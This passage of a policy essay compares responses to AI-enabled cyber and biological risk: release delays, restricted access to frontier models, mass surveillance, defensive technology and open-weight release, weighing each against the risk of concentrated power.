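| Time to repair half the flaws | 3-month lag | 6½-month lag | 1-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
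| 2 months | 35% | 11% | 2% |
| 6 months | 71% | 47% | 25% |
| 2 years | 92% | 83% | 71% |

Each extra month of delay helps a company that repairs flaws quickly a lot, but a town council that takes two years to repair half its flaws would still be exposed after a year's delay. Glasswing's public record looks even worse than the bottom row, though it is incomplete and includes many findings that developers had only just received.

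Defenders also have to get each repair onto users' machines before the buffer ends, as *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed in its Firefox experiment. In biology, a few months may be enough to write a rule for DNA suppliers but not to vaccinate the world. Even the COVID-19 vaccine, which set a speed record, took longer than any of the measured lags.

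Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the spread of an ability for a while, or researchers can predict it sooner. Prediction has the advantage that nobody has to give anything up. But Toner accepts that a buffer might be too short, or that there might be none at all if someone found a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking.

### Restricting the strongest models

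Anthropic tried restricting access to AI models on a large scale in 2026. From April, about 150 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026). In June, the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and kept Mythos for selected users. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the November versions of Fable and Mythos are the same model at the same price, except that Mythos lacks the safeguards on hacking and biology. Security and life sciences organisations can apply for Mythos, but firms can't get it for ordinary software work. On 30 November, Anthropic extended access to verified American public-sector security teams, according to its *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

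On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive went further, announcing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

Pausing a model's release keeps it from criminals but lets the company's staff go on using it, so their lead over outsiders grows. If the company pauses training instead, nobody has the new model, including its own staff, though rivals may keep going. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, which probably requires an agreement with China. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days.

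Amodei also wants the government to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that developers may have to slow down to give society time "to harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

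Deciding who gets a restricted model is a form of power. A bank with Mythos can find flaws that a smaller competitor will miss. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests for the first time. Whatever the reason, it is hard for outsiders to check a company that can choose who tests its models.

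If a government makes the decision instead, Lawfare warns that officials who apply unknown standards may favour companies they get along with. Rules about release also don't cover what a company does with a model inside its own offices, where Davidson and Hadshar expect some of the most dangerous plots to begin. One of the principles for new laws in Amodei's essay would help with this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

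Toner's main objection is to restriction that never ends. Controlling the frontier means watching a few enormous data centres, which remains feasible because the frontier always requires a lot of computing power. Controlling a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid, means watching more people every year as the cost falls. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had kept shrinking until the soil of a large plot of land contained enough. Inspectors would have had to watch every landowner and would still have missed some. Even with uranium as scarce as it really is, enforcing nuclear controls has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

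### Watching everyone

Bostrom's remedy for a world where weapons of mass destruction are easy to make is preventive policing, or stopping people before they act. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record in all directions. AI software analyses the recordings and alerts a human officer when it detects something suspicious. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world economic output. He chose the Orwellian name to remind readers what else a government could do with such a system.

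Bostrom argues that if one person could destroy a city with household materials, ordinary policing would fail and surveillance might be the only thing that worked. But he warns that surveillance could also help a despotic government suppress its critics and make its rule permanent. Even building the system in advance and leaving it switched off would be risky, since a later government could turn it on. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve the system's use and showing officials only the information they need.

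False alarms would also give officials great power. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation about skill and motive, that 800 of the world's 8 billion people are planning mass murder (an invented number). If a system caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged only 1 in 10,000 innocent people, its list would contain 792 plotters and 800,000 innocent people. Only about one suspect in 1,000 would be guilty, but the police would have legal grounds to search or detain anyone on the list.

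Whether surveillance is worth the risk of dictatorship depends mostly on how likely a catastrophic attack is without it, and nobody knows whether that chance is closer to 1% or 0.1% a year. Suppose it is 1%, and surveillance cuts it to 0.1% but creates a 0.5% yearly chance of a lasting dictatorship. Over 30 years, the chance of an attack falls from 26% to 3%, and people accept a 14% chance of dictatorship in return. If the yearly chance of an attack was only 0.1% to begin with, they accept the same 14% to remove a risk of at most 3%.

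Other measures would record much less. Ball proposes that when an AI system does something that seriously affects other people's safety or property, investigators should be able to trace the action to a responsible person or organisation. People could still use AI anonymously in many settings. Tracing would help catch an attacker who rents an AI agent, but someone who runs an open-weight model at home could disable the tracing.

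### Strengthening defences

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, hopes to avoid the choice between chaos and a powerful protector. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, though he says the d can also stand for decentralised, democratic or differential. It means speeding up technologies that protect people, such as secure software, vaccines and clean indoor air, relative to those that help people attack or control others. He gives the example of Switzerland, where mountains made conquest difficult and so helped people govern themselves.

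*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes the related argument that controlling who has advanced AI becomes less feasible as more developers build it, and that controls also block useful work. It therefore calls for society to reduce the harm that a given AI ability does once people have it, through measures that prevent a harmful use, defend against it or repair the damage afterwards. A hospital, for example, could make its passwords harder to steal, keep patient records on a separate network and practise restoring them from backups.

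Some defences increase the power of whoever runs them. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) calls for a "digital immune system" of AI that learns what normal behaviour looks like and reacts to anything unusual. This is ordinary security on a hospital's own servers, but it would be surveillance if a government applied it to everybody's bank payments and messages. Other defences, such as repairing software flaws or cleaning the air, require no information about anyone, so they reduce the danger from individuals without helping a ruler. They may even weaken a would-be dictator, because people who feel safe have less reason to accept emergency powers, and well-secured military systems are harder for a plotter to take over.

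Speed is the main difficulty. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model suggests that defenders eventually win only if they find and repair nearly all the flaws. In biology, Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a much better AI model would be enough to protect people from a weaker one, because attack may be so much easier than defence. Clean air or a universal vaccine would also benefit everyone, so no single company has much reason to pay for them.

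Buterin himself came to think that defence might need more time. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he proposed a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would need weekly approval from three international bodies to keep running. The bodies could approve only all of the chips or none, so they couldn't switch off a rival's chips while leaving an ally's running. Unlike selective release, a general shutdown wouldn't give any company a private lead, though a government might still cheat by using chips that lacked this control.

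### Spreading access widely

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI and teaches at Harvard, argued against centralised control in *All Watched Over*, a July 2026 post on the blog Windows on Theory. In the 1960s, computers were huge machines that many people on the left associated with the military. Californian hobbyists wanted small, cheap computers that individuals could own, and their movement led to the Apple II. Barak fears AI is moving in the opposite direction, into ever larger data centres, and he wants no company, government or AI system to have "a monopoly on intelligence".

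Barak accepts that AI's risks are real, but argues that real threats have often led governments to take away too much freedom. There were many Soviet spies in America during Senator Joseph McCarthy's hunt for communists in the 1950s. Real terrorists were also plotting while the National Security Agency carried out the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. In both cases, Barak thinks people later saw that the loss of liberty hadn't been worth it. He wants developers to invest in safeguards and to test how serious the risks are and how well the safeguards work.

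The comparison is less reassuring for biology, because nobody can undo an epidemic, whereas Americans recovered much of the freedom they lost in the 1950s. But a dictatorship that no longer needs human soldiers might also be irreversible, which strengthens Barak's argument.

Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from an open-weight model on their phone, even without a signal. No company can raise the price of that model or withdraw it. AISI worries about this permanence, because once somebody has downloaded a dangerous model, the developer can't ban that person or improve the model's safeguards. According to Mozilla, Washington debated banning open-weight models in 2026 and decided against it.

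Wide access probably does less to restrain rulers than its supporters hope. A citizen can download a good model such as Kimi, but doesn't have the data centre that a government or AI company uses to run a million copies. Wide access can still keep people from depending on one company's goodwill, and it lets outside researchers check what powerful models do.

There is now some evidence about how much harm open release causes. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Lambert's argument from early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos openly in April. In Lambert's view, the open-weight GLM-5.3 had since reached a similar level, and more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of new harm. Then came "Black October", a flood of critical flaws in widely used software. Lambert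 still largely stands by the argument but is nervous about it, and doubts that "fine" is the right word for the expensive changes software companies now face.

Many newly announced security flaws may mean that defenders are doing their job, so the announcements don't prove that open-weight models have caused great damage. Attackers also need time to learn a new tool, so the quiet month before the announcements doesn't show that the models are safe.

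### Which responses reduce both dangers

| Response | Outsiders' power to harm | Insiders' power to rule |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs, vaccines and clean air | Falls, often slowly | Stays the same or falls |
| Outside evaluators in AI companies | Falls slightly | Falls |
| A delay of some months before release | Falls if defenders use the time | Rises somewhat |
| Restriction without an end date | Falls at first, then recovers | Rises |
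| Surveillance of everyone | Falls a lot if the system works | Rises a lot |
| Immediate open release of the best models | Rises | Probably falls a little |

The top two responses reduce both dangers, so governments have good reason to start with them even if they disagree about which danger is greater. DNA screening also belongs near the top, because it checks a small number of unusual orders rather than the whole population. The other responses reduce one danger but increase the other. A short delay offers the best trade-off among them, provided defenders get early access and the delay really ends. If small hospitals and town councils can't get the restricted model, or have nobody to install the repairs, the delay mainly benefits organisations that were already well protected.

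This ranking could change with new evidence. For restriction, what matters most is how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. If the lag shrank to a few weeks, holding back a closed model would hardly slow attackers. If it grew to two years and defenders learned to repair most serious flaws in two months, holding a model back would help far more than it does today.

Evidence about biology could justify stricter measures. If a trial like Active Site's found that most beginners could complete the laboratory work with a current model, it would be easier to defend restricting models' biological abilities for many years, because defenses such as cleaner air and better vaccines take years to put in place. Surveillance would remain a last resort, but Bostrom's argument for it would be stronger if attackers didn't need special materials whose orders suppliers could screen.

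The case for wide access would be stronger if Anthropic's partners used Mythos to take business from excluded competitors, or if officials approved models according to a company's political loyalty. Researchers could look for evidence of this by comparing firms that barely qualified for a restricted model with similar firms that narrowly missed out.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench useless rules if they act too early and may leave people unprotected if they wait. Expiry dates would make acting early less risky. For example, a restriction could lapse after a year unless its supporters showed that it had reduced harm and that defenders had used the time to prepare.
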